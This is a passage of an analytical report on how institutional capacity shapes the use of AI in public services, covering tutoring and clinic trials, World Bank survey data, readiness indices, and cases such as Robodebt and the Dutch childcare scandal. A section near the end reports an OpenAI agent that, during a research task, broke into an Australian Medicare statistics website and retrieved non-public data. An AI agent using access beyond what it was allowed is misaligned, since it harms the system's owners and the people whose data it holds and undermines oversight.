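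The older adaptive software in India, which chose each child's exercises, helped weak pupils at least as much as strong ones. A general chatbot mostly responds to what a pupil types, so it may favour those who already read and write English well.

In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, they report a gain of 0.37 standard deviations from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. About 1,000 pupils took part, but the researchers assigned them by school, and there were only 11 schools. The sessions were in addition to ordinary maths lessons.

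In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested learning more strictly, with an exam taken without AI. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey first practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version with safeguards, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those who had no AI, but scored 17 percent lower on the exam. Those with the safeguarded version did 127 percent better in practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. Practice scores alone would have overstated how much students learned with either chatbot.

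The safeguarded version gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had written these hints and listed the common mistakes for each problem. A weak school might lack teachers who could do this well, but a ministry would need to prepare the material only once for each curriculum, just as Andhra Pradesh needed only a small central team to run its payment system.

### What the hosts supplied

Each institution brought a good deal of its own capacity to these trials, and outsiders added more:

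| Trial | What the host already had | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's courts | Judges chosen by examination, an academy to train them, decades of written judgments | The chatbot, the lecturers, certificates from a Swiss university |
| Penda Health | Electronic records, regular audits, managers who coached staff | The AI model, technical advice and computing credits from OpenAI |
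| Kano clinics | Electronic records, a laboratory, physicians on site | The feedback system, and staff to guide patients through the study |
| Nigerian schools | Teachers to guide the sessions | The chatbot and the design of the programme |

A weaker institution could copy some of these things. Mehmood and colleagues took most of JudgeGPT's library from a single legal database, and another country could assemble one centrally if its courts keep written judgments. The models cost very little. Local supervision is much harder to copy, and the Penda studies suggest that it matters. Penda had introduced electronic records in 2017 and a simpler reminder system in 2019. Together with other efforts, the reminders had raised its officers' compliance with national guidelines from about 40 percent to over 90 percent. Even at Penda, the AI tool made little difference until managers pushed officers to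 respond to it.

Agweyu and colleagues argue the opposite, that Penda's high standards may have left the tool less to improve and clinics with fewer resources might gain more. As with India's payment cards, a weaker institution has more room to improve but may be less able to use the technology. A clinic that still used paper records, for example, couldn't use this version of AI Consult. A trial within one well-run network can't show which effect is larger.

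Penda and EHA are also private organisations that chose to take part. A public clinic in rural Nigeria would have fewer staff and probably no physician to catch mistakes. In the Kano study, the health workers said they would normally have referred 77 percent of their patients to a physician. Where there is no physician to refer patients to, even mediocre advice might be better than none, but a health worker who can't tell good suggestions from bad would act on both.

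## Surveys and indices of governments' readiness for AI

Trials of AI in public services have taken place only in institutions able to host one, such as Penda Health or Pakistan's courts. Surveys and indices cover many more countries, including ones without trials, but they mostly record what governments have bought, what laws they have passed and what officials report about themselves. The largest recent collection of such data is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026.

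### Adopt, adapt, then build

The World Bank expects AI's effect on poorer countries to depend on what AI can do, how concentrated the industry is, and whether countries have complements such as electricity, schooling and data in local languages. The capabilities that matter most are for work that usually needs an expert, such as reading an X-ray, because poor countries lack experts. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the leading models and the chips and data centres behind them. Other countries therefore depend on technology they don't control, but they can use it without paying to develop it. The complements are scarcest in the countries with the fewest experts.

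It therefore advises governments to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and build their own models only in rare cases. An agency that still keeps some records on paper might let staff use a chatbot for drafting and translation. One with working databases could adapt a model to search its own policy documents. Singapore set out to train language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, then switched to customising open models once better ones became available.

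Matching ambition to capacity in this way limits the damage a weak agency can do with a system it can't run, but it also limits what the agency can gain. The World Bank (2026) said in the press release that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. That condition is hard to meet, because improving institutions is a large part of what takes a century.

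The World Bank also reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. This figure is easy to misread. Researchers screened more than 280,000 papers with the help of GPT-5 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Studies left |
|---|---|
| Concern a health tool based on AI | 9,762 |
| Support frontline staff such as nurses | 22% |
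| Tested the tool in practice | Under 4% |
| Did so in a setting with few resources | 57 |
| Measured a causal effect on health, care or cost | 17 |

The 17 studies are 0.2 percent of the 9,762, but the rest include studies that measured effects on patients and that the researchers excluded because they covered tools for hospital specialists or trials in well-equipped clinics. Of the 57 studies that reached the last stage, 30 percent measured such effects. Still, a health ministry in a poor country has only about 17 studies to go on, covering all diseases and kinds of tool.

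### What governments buy

The World Bank used GPT-5 to find contracts for AI among six million public contracts. It separated tools for internal work, such as choosing which tax returns to audit, from tools for frontline staff and the public.

| Countries' income | Contracts for internal work | Contracts for frontline services | Share internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 338 | 36 | 90% |
| Lower middle | 1,302 | 149 | 90% |
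| Upper middle | 1,190 | 146 | 89% |
| High | 11,156 | 1,443 | 89% |

The split is almost the same at every income level. Rich countries account for 80 percent of the contracts, partly because one of the main sources is the European Union's tender database. The contract data also leave out free tools and donor-funded pilots, which may matter more in poor countries.

In low- and lower-middle-income countries, governments buy internal tools mostly to support decisions, analyse satellite images and maps, and warn of hazards. Frontline tools there are mainly for hazard warnings, transport, farming and biometric identification. Across all countries, 78.5 percent of the systems predict or optimise, and only 7.6 percent are generative. The trials of chatbots in courts and clinics therefore cover a small part of what governments buy.

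A typical internal tool needs only a few skilled operators. Kenya's judiciary, for example, has an algorithm that proposes a mediator for each suitable court case from a pool of more than 1,500. Finding a mediator used to take up to ten days, and now most cases have one within a day. The World Bank projects that the algorithm will raise the share of cases resolved by up to 8 percent over time. Like India's payment reforms, such a system relies on a small central team more than on thousands of local offices, but a fault in it affects all its users at once.

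Internal tools need good records, and most governments have the software to keep them. The World Bank's data from December 2025 give the number of countries with each kind of system:

| Countries' income | Tax, finance and staff systems | "Disruptive technologies", including AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 to 24, depending on the system | 6 |
| Lower middle | 43 to 50 | 32 |
| Upper middle | 48 to 53 | 35 |
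| High | 64 to 67 | 58 |

Governments that have digital systems do not always use them well. Some offices keep parallel paper files or leave forms half empty, and two thirds of the experts surveyed in Latin America and the Caribbean said that government systems there were only partly digitised. The World Bank warns that AI trained on such records may learn who gets measured instead of what is happening. Suppose only well-run clinics record every patient, and a model uses the records to decide where to send medicine. It will send too much to the well-run clinics, even if neglected ones have more sick people. The model would then amplify the advantage of well-run clinics because of gaps in the data, even if no one intended it.

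### What officials report

For the same report, the World Bank sent a survey on AI to authorities in 129 economies. Digital agencies or similar bodies in 57 of them completed the main part, including 12 low-income and 12 lower-middle-income economies. Each low-income government's answer therefore moves that group's results by about 8 percentage points. Governments that can answer a long survey are probably better organised than those that can't, so the results may make poor countries look readier than they are.

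Officials most often named the quality and availability of data as the obstacle to using AI internally. For frontline services, they cited skills, internet access and language. More than three quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments said AI's limited ability in local languages was an important barrier.

These answers show which obstacles officials notice, and those may not be the ones that matter most. In Karnataka, an official filling in such a survey might have blamed the fingerprint readers or the phone network, although the scheme failed largely because health officers excused almost every absence. The list of obstacles included "limited political interest and leadership", but an agency may be reluctant to say that about its own minister.

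The survey also gives some idea of how well governments could oversee AI. About 80 percent of the low- and lower-middle-income governments had no way, or only basic ways such as usage statistics, to evaluate the performance of their AI systems. Of these governments, 17 percent had formal guidelines on how civil servants should use generative AI, compared with 54 percent of richer governments. None of the low-income governments had an organisation-wide licence for such tools.

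A separate survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, cited by the World Bank, found that 44 percent had used AI in their work and 9 percent had received guidance on it. Court clerks may therefore already be pasting case files into a public chatbot, with no record of who did so, even where the government has no official AI projects.

### How many people use AI

By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was about 5 percent in middle-income countries (5.8 in the richer half of the group and 4.7 in the poorer half) and 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

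The gap is wider for whole populations, because fewer people in poor countries are online. If 90 percent of people in a rich country and 30 percent in a poor one use the internet, about 22 percent of the rich country's population would use ChatGPT, compared with 0.2 percent of the poor country's. The ratio would be about 100, compared with 36 among internet users.

*Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the source of these figures as web-traffic data that end in May 2025, which is old for such a fast-moving technology. Such data may also miss people who use AI through a phone app or WhatsApp, as the Kenyan business owners did.

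Firms seem to be catching up faster than individuals. The World Bank finds that firms in developing countries are now as likely to use AI as firms in the United States. They still lag in more complex uses, and smaller firms lag behind larger ones. The World Bank's survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers, so it leaves out the street traders and family farms that employ many people in poor countries.

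### Rules without enforcement

Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data protection law, and 43 of the economies require organisations to tell people when a machine makes a decision about them. These laws protect people only if someone can detect breaches and stop them. The World Bank assessed regulators in 53 economies against a minimum set of practices and found that economies at every income level struggled with enforcement, even where the laws themselves were sound.

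Rich countries struggle with enforcement too. Italy's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €20 million for unlawfully processing personal data, including biometric data. The company has neither paid the fine nor deleted the data. Italy had a law, a competent regulator and a clear finding, but it could not easily enforce the decision against a company based abroad.

Weak states that copy laws they can't enforce also risk the capability trap that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock described. The EU's AI Act is the obvious model, but most of its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Six economies outside the EU have passed their own laws covering AI in every sector, all since the start of 2025. The World Bank considers it too early to recommend such laws to all developing countries and suggests starting with existing laws and voluntary industry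 standards. Even voluntary standards need someone to check compliance, and the Bank accepts that companies don't always have an incentive to follow them.

In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Even in the United Kingdom, the Alan Turing Institute found that regulators in several sectors lacked knowledge of AI. The World Bank suggests that several regulators share a team of specialists, because few countries could staff a team for each regulator.

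**Testing.** To test an AI system, a regulator or agency has to compare its decisions on local cases with the correct ones. In Bangladesh, researchers did this for a model that used mobile phone records to find the poorest households for cash payments. They visited 5,000 households to measure how much each consumed, which gave them correct answers to check the model against. The model identified only 32 percent of the poor households, compared with 52 percent for an older method based on a survey of people's possessions and 21 percent for random selection.

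Routine checks can take much less staff time. Suppose a benefits system wrongly decides 5 percent of its cases. If staff re-decide 400 randomly chosen cases by hand each year, they can estimate the error rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to notice a rise to 8 percent. At half an hour per case, the check would take one person about five weeks. But it would include only about 20 cases from a minority that makes up 5 percent of claimants, so the system could treat that group badly without anyone noticing.

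Whoever checks the AI must also be able to decide the cases correctly. A ministry that bought AI because it had too few doctors or caseworkers still needs some of them to test it. AI can substitute for much of an institution's expertise, but the institution needs at least a little of that expertise to oversee the AI.

Regulators need the legal right to see how an AI system works, but vendors may have no duty to show them. Governments can write that duty into contracts, along with the right to take their data to another supplier. Governments also need the legal power to stop a system. In 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises. In January 2026, the Philippine government blocked the chatbot Grok over sexual images made without people's consent. It lifted the ban five days later, after Grok's developer, xAI, added safeguards.

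Neither country is rich, yet both acted, so a government doesn't need a large staff of AI experts to act. But both products were in public view, and each government only had to order a company to stop. A regulator would find it much harder to discover that a model inside a ministry was wrongly rejecting pension claims, and would then have to confront its own government.

### Three country indices

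Several organisations combine this kind of information into a single score for each country. The International Monetary Fund published its AI Preparedness Index in 2024. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index measures digital government in general.

| Index | Components | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index, 2024 | Digital infrastructure; skills and labour policies; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics | Singapore, Denmark, United States |
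| Government AI Readiness Index, 2024 edition | Government; technology sector; data and infrastructure | United States, Singapore |
| GovTech Maturity Index, 2022 edition | Core government systems; online services; engagement with citizens; laws, strategies and skills | South Korea, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |

For each of 174 countries, the IMF puts existing statistics on a common scale and averages them. Oxford Insights does much the same for 188 countries and adds its own research, for example on whether a government has a national AI strategy. The World Bank relies heavily on a questionnaire that officials fill in. Low-income countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, are at or near the bottom of all three indices.

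A government's score can depend heavily on what an index counts. The United States does well on the Government AI Readiness Index largely because of its technology companies, but having those companies doesn't show that its officials use AI well. A government can also gain points by publishing a strategy, which takes a few people a few months to write and is easy to copy. More than 80 countries had published one by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had, according to the World Bank.

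None of these editions directly measures whether a government can oversee AI. The IMF's component for regulation and ethics combines a general rating of government effectiveness with a measure of how well the law adapts to digital business. Oxford Insights counts things like data protection laws and ethical principles. A country could score well on both without having any officials who have tested an AI system. The World Bank's assessment of enforcement in 53 economies comes closer, but it concerns data protection, which is only one part of overseeing AI.

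Averaging also hides weak points. A country that scores 0.7 on each of four components has the same average as one that scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on oversight. If safe use of AI needs all four, as in Kremer's chain of tasks, multiplying the scores is a better guide, and it gives the first country 0.24 and the second 0.07. All three indices give their main components equal weight, which is simple but isn't based on evidence about which components matter.

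To show that an index predicts how well countries do with AI and doesn't just measure wealth, researchers would have to compare countries with similar incomes and see whether those with higher scores later got better results from AI. The World Bank reports something close to such a test for a different index, the United Nations' E-Government Development Index. Researchers asked four leading language models how to use 20 public services in each of 166 countries, and the models gave better answers about countries that scored higher on the index.

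But they also did slightly better on countries whose main official language is English, even after the researchers allowed for income and other signs of government readiness. The researchers then had AI agents navigate government websites, and the index predicted the agents' success much less well. Their success depended mostly on how each site was built. Whatever its ranking, a government could therefore make its services easier for citizens' AI tools to use by publishing its forms and rules as ordinary text instead of scanned images.

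## Case reports from weak institutions and strong ones

Case reports can show what happened when an office began to use a particular AI system, which an index of government AI strategies cannot. The reports suggest that in weak institutions, useful output often fails to reach anyone who can act on it, while in strong ones, officials can act on bad output hundreds of thousands of times before anyone stops them.

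### Eight projects already running

*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* is based on interviews in June and July 2025 with 17 people, ten who built AI systems and seven who knew the fields the systems served. They worked on eight projects in seven countries. One of the smallest was VetBot, an Indian chatbot for livestock farmers, which had fewer than 500 users. The largest was PROMPTS, a text-message health service for about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

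The study's best evidence for its conclusion that AI can't replace missing foundations comes from two health chatbots in India. CataractBot answers questions from eye patients, and doctors check its answers. The doctors had already been advising patients in WhatsApp groups, so the software shortened a job they were doing anyway. ASHABot serves about 5,000 community health workers. When its library lacks an answer, it forwards the question to local experts and combines their replies. The experts had other work, and their replies often came too late to help the patient.

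The two chatbots differ in urgency as well as in the capacity behind them. A patient at home expects to wait for a doctor, while a health worker with a patient in the room needs an answer at once. The researchers also didn't measure whether either chatbot improved care. If ASHABot answered nine questions in ten correctly and the tenth went unanswered, health workers who previously had nobody to ask would have gained a great deal, even though the part that depends on overworked experts had failed.

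PROMPTS is harder to fit to the conclusion. It receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. A small program first estimates how risky each one is, and a language model handles about 80 percent of them. A human help desk takes the other 2,400 or so, including the medical and urgent ones. The AI therefore substitutes for a large amount of routine labour, but the service needed a good deal of capacity to get there. People labelled about 100,000 old messages by hand to train the screening program, and the service runs under the names of county governments that signed agreements with it.

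Other projects needed similar work. Shiksha Copilot, which writes lesson plans for Indian schools, needs teachers to review about 4,800 plans per state, 800 for each of six grades, and to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. VetBot's experts found that it recommended goat treatments to farmers asking about lambs, because the Tamil words for the two animals are similar. An organisation without vets to read the chatbot's answers would probably have missed this. Even these projects lacked the time and money to check for subtler harms, such as caste bias.

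The researchers picked only projects that were already in use, free to users and run by non-profit organisations. All eight had therefore found a host able to launch them, and the sample leaves out any ministry that tried a chatbot and gave up. It can show what working projects relied on, but not how often weak institutions fail or whether strong ones gain more. Two of the four researchers had helped to build three of the systems, including CataractBot and ASHABot. Those two stayed out of the interviews, and interviewees checked written summaries of their projects. These steps guard against factual errors, but less well against a shared view of why things went wrong.

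### From the dashboard to the village

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, give the example of a landslide forecast that never gets from a dashboard to the village, which has the same weakness as ASHABot's unanswered questions. Their organisation, Eticas, assessed a landslide system in Rwanda, one of thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region that it examined for Germany's development agency. It recommended adding data on population and construction so that the risk maps would reflect where people live now as well as where past landslides were recorded. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say several of the most important findings across their work concerned offices with no staff or mandate to respond to a system's output.

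Their most detailed case is a child-welfare system in a Latin American country they do not name. Each month the system ranked children by risk so that local offices would know whom to help first. The model used 280 variables about 3.9 million children, and its reported score was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. That is a high score, but the outcome the model predicted was rare. About 3 in 1,000 children entered the programme in question, which separated them from their families.

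In a group of 100,000 children, about 300 will enter the programme. The system suggests an alert for the top 5 percent, or 5,000 children. The audit found that it caught 73 percent of the children who were later separated, which is about 220 of the 300. It misses the other 80, and about 4,780 of the 5,000 alerts are for children who will not be separated. An office with plenty of caseworkers could visit everyone on the list and still find the model useful, but an office with few would have to choose among the 5,000 and might wrongly assume that a child without an alert was safe.

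Separation was also a poor proxy for harm. The developers chose it because the model could predict it well, but many children suffer serious abuse or neglect that the agency never learns about. Its scores therefore directed caseworkers towards children who resembled past cases. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high risk score, plausibly because many migrant children had no national identification number and so hardly appeared in the records. The model could not supply the fuller records that would have helped.

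Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. They attribute the shortage to a lack of money rather than capacity, because nobody with influence over these systems has to pay for scrutiny, and skilled auditors appear where there is paid work. Their own audits were small and fairly cheap, which supports their argument, though an auditing organisation has an obvious interest in making it.

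Money would not have solved the problem in every case they describe. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access. In the child-welfare case, the audit was finished and paid for, so keeping it private was a deliberate choice.

### Robodebt

Australia has the records and staff that these projects lacked. Its welfare agency pays unemployed and low-paid people according to what they earn each fortnight. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, the agency looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax office records. Where the tax records gave only a total, the software spread it evenly over the year.

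Suppose a casual worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no work and honestly claims benefits for the other half. The software averages the 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so the worker appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits and reported none of it. The agency asked workers in this position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old, and claimed a debt if they sent no proof.

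Staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. Automation let the agency begin as many as 20,000 investigations in a week. According to the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people and collected about 750 million of it.

Several of the usual safeguards had detected the problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way had no legal basis. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove them. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not file the appeals that would have led to a public ruling. Front-line staff complained to their managers. The national ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 without settling whether it was legal,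 and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, while conceding a test case in the Federal Court. In 2023 the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that software of this kind hides failure from the people in charge. In Niu's account, the agency presumed that its debts were correct, claimants could not easily contest them, and ministers didn't see the harm until it was enormous. This describes the claimants' position well, but newspapers and a Senate inquiry were reporting on wrongful debts by early 2017. Ministers had enough information to ask whether the scheme was lawful, and a reason not to ask, because the government had counted on the savings in its budget.

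### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a program, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The program sent high-scoring applications to an official rather than deciding them itself. The official did not learn what had caused the score.

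The worst harm came from what the authority did next. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a document or not paying all of their share of the bill, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also treated all the customers of some childcare agencies as suspects. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected and has since recognised many more. Families lost homes, and over a thousand children from affected families went into care, though the debts may not explain every case.

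The courts contributed to the delay. The highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not act. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, which had demanded a hard line on fraud. The cabinet resigned the next month. According to Niu, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also emphasised rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and limited remedies.

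### What carries over to better AI

Neither scheme used advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was averaging income across fortnights, a calculation any accountant could have checked, and most of the harm in the Dutch scheme came from a legal rule that officials applied by hand. A capable modern system might have avoided Robodebt's error by using payslips to work out what each person earned each fortnight.

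Even if such a system wrongly accused only 2 percent of the people it investigated, at 20,000 cases a week that would be 400 people a week, or about 20,800 a year. That is about as many people as the Australian agency's staff had investigated in a year before the scheme. Tribunals and legal aid offices don't automatically grow with the caseload. Claimants may also find a language model's error harder to prove than bad arithmetic, since they can't repeat the calculation.

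Better software would not have changed what the governments asked for, either. An accurate system can still treat a missing reply as proof of a debt if its owners want it to. High capacity made the harm possible in both countries. A state needs reliable addresses, income records and debt collectors to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for money they don't owe, and a weak state would have struggled to find those people.

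### The same tool for other aims

The clearest evidence that capacity and intent are separate comes from China, where the government uses AI effectively for repression. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) combined records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on protests. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that places that had bought more of it had less unrest later.

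Places that buy cameras may differ in other ways from places that don't, so the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest where the government had already invested in facial recognition. This evidence is fairly persuasive, but the protest data come from news reports, which censorship could distort, and governments that bought cameras may have tightened control in other ways. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers.

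This is a success by the measures researchers use for other public technology. The officials bought a system, used it and got the result they wanted. This would raise their score on an index that counted only institutional capacity.

A legal limit on a system does not guarantee compliance either, but a court can enforce it, as one did in Buenos Aires. The city was legally allowed to use its facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, after civil society groups had sued, a court ordered technical examinations, which found queries about more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the system was then ruled unconstitutional. The system was stopped because the groups could sue and the court could have it examined.

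### Which failures come to notice

One well-documented case can refute a general claim, such as that a capable administration makes automated decisions safe. But the cases that come to light aren't a random sample. Suppose a strong state and a weak one each run 100 harmful systems. Journalists, courts and auditors uncover 20 of them in the strong state and 2 in the weak one. Anyone counting scandals would conclude that the strong state was ten times as dangerous. The best accounts of automated injustice come from countries like Australia and the Netherlands partly for this reason, so their origin is weak evidence of where such injustice is most common.

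Victims also have to know that something has happened and whom to tell. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) compares national cybersecurity scores with what earlier fieldwork found in homes in Jordan. The country has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, which both count towards its score. A domestic worker may still not know that a camera in the living room is streaming to someone's phone, and may have no authority to complain to. The paper collects no new data, so it can't show how many households are in this position. But it explains how harm can go unrecorded in a country whose institutions look sound, even if the regulator could enforce the law.

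Niu tests whether countries with more capable governments have fewer visible AI failures. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, and the failures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. When a country's online public services improved by 0.1 on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. The number of incidents per person did not change detectably.

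The estimate is only about twice its standard error, and a second version of the test relies on six countries. The sample covers ten rich democracies, so it can't show what happens in poor countries. Niu accepts a larger problem, which is that few failures would appear in news reports whether a government prevented them or hid them. Telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as random checks of decisions that nobody has complained about.

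### A breach that the company reported

Governments also have to oversee AI systems that they neither bought nor run. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, is the successor to the department behind Robodebt. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament:

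| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending gets into the site and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email, about 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
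| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

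Australia learned what the agent had done only because OpenAI told it by email, and might never have found out if OpenAI had not searched its old records. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days of delay, including about a month after its own staff had recorded the breach. The government was responsible for the other nine. The Prime Minister's department has since published its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which found both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

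This is a government judging its own performance, but the finding is unflattering enough to be credible. It also fits the Karnataka and Robodebt cases, in which information reached an office but did not lead to a decision. Here, though, Australia could respond once the right people knew. It ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a set time. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models.

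A country with a smaller market and fewer security staff might not have received even a late email, or might have been unable to confirm its contents. Australia's plan would make it less dependent on companies' goodwill, but a duty to report works only if somebody can tell when a company has not reported. PM&C accepts that developers know most about what their models do. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people who could test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

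## Arguments about more capable AI and which societies can absorb it safely

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website was working through a research task on its own. The trials in courts, clinics and schools tested much more limited assistants, built on models from 2023 to 2025, which wrote text for a person who then decided what to do. By late 2026, AI agents can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Testing such agents in a ministry and publishing the results would take a year or two, and by then the ministry could buy something better, so anyone advising a government has to extrapolate from trials of older systems.

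Some of the older findings depended on the quality of the model and are the most likely to become outdated. The model in Kano, for example, gave a lot of bad advice, and a better one would presumably give less. Other findings depended on the organisation. Penda's clinical officers often ignored sound advice, and Karnataka's health officers excused absences that the machines had recorded correctly. A better model doesn't fix an official's failure to act on its output, but an agent might make that official unnecessary by taking the next step itself.

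### Handing over a whole process

In Kremer's chain of tasks, a tool that takes over one step does little for an office that performs poorly at every step, but an agent that takes over several steps does far more. In the earlier example, the strong office gets each of three steps right 90 percent of the time and the weak office 20 percent. An agent added to either office might be right 95 percent of the time at any step it takes over.

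| Steps the agent takes over | Strong office, paid correctly | Weak office, paid correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.8% |
| One | 77% | 3.8% |
| Two | 81% | 18% |
| All three | 86% | 86% |

If the agent does two of the steps, the weak office gains about twice as many percentage points as the strong one (17 against 8), and if it does all three, the gap between the offices disappears. Even an agent that got each step right only 80 percent of the time would pay 51 percent of claims correctly, which is worse than the strong office manages by itself but much better than the weak one.

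The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, expects agents to take over processes in roughly this way. IDB's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of renewing a business licence, where an agent would look up the firm in the registry, read its inspection records, check for inconsistencies and pass on only the cases that need human judgement. In many countries, people now have to carry documents between agencies whose computers can't exchange data. Agents might be able to work across those systems before they are joined up, partly through the Model Context Protocol, a 2024 standard for connecting agents to databases and software. Joined-up systems, one of the more demanding complements to AI, would then no longer be needed first.

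IDB's working examples come from Estonia, where linked AI assistants cover more than 18 government organisations, and from the US Government Publishing Office. Both countries already had good digital records. In Punjab, some doctors were present at every official inspection and absent from both surprise visits. An agent that relied on such inspection records would process false information quickly and consistently.

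The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, makes the broadest case for leapfrogging in *Delivering AI Impact* (2026). It argues that poorer countries have fewer old computer systems to replace, so they can design services around AI from the start, much as Germany and Japan caught up in the nineteenth century by adopting technologies invented elsewhere. In the Philippines, the institute helped the government pilot an AI tool that detects landslides in satellite images. The tool expanded the landslide inventory's coverage from 0.3 to 19 percent of the country's land and cut the analysis time from a week to two hours. The government could then update its risk maps after every typhoon instead of every five years. A small mapping office could hardly have matched that by hiring more surveyors.

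The historical comparison also supports the other side. The institute says Germany and Japan caught up because they reorganised their states, for example by standardising administration and investing in skills, so capacity grew along with the technology. It accepts that AI works only where governments have institutional and digital foundations, and it reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. The landslide maps also need ordinary government work to have any effect, since the plan is to tie them to budgets and building codes.

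AI can also supply scarce expertise directly. *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World*, a post from the Center for Global Development think tank, argues that the internet changed only peripheral parts of public services, such as online enrolment, whereas AI can contribute to the lesson or the consultation itself. Its examples include a study in Sierra Leone, where 12 hours of maths tutoring with AI in class raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations, and a simulation in Rwanda, where leading models answered clinical questions better than local clinicians. But answering a question about a patient is easier than examining one, and the Kano trial suggests that the gap between the two can be large.

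Auditing may be the most promising use of AI for a weak state. Aircraft and cars record their own faults, but governments often learn of a failure years later, from an evaluation. IGC's *AI needs to focus on the systems that drive development* suggests that AI could flag medicine shortages and wrongful exclusions from welfare as they arise.

### What agents leave undone

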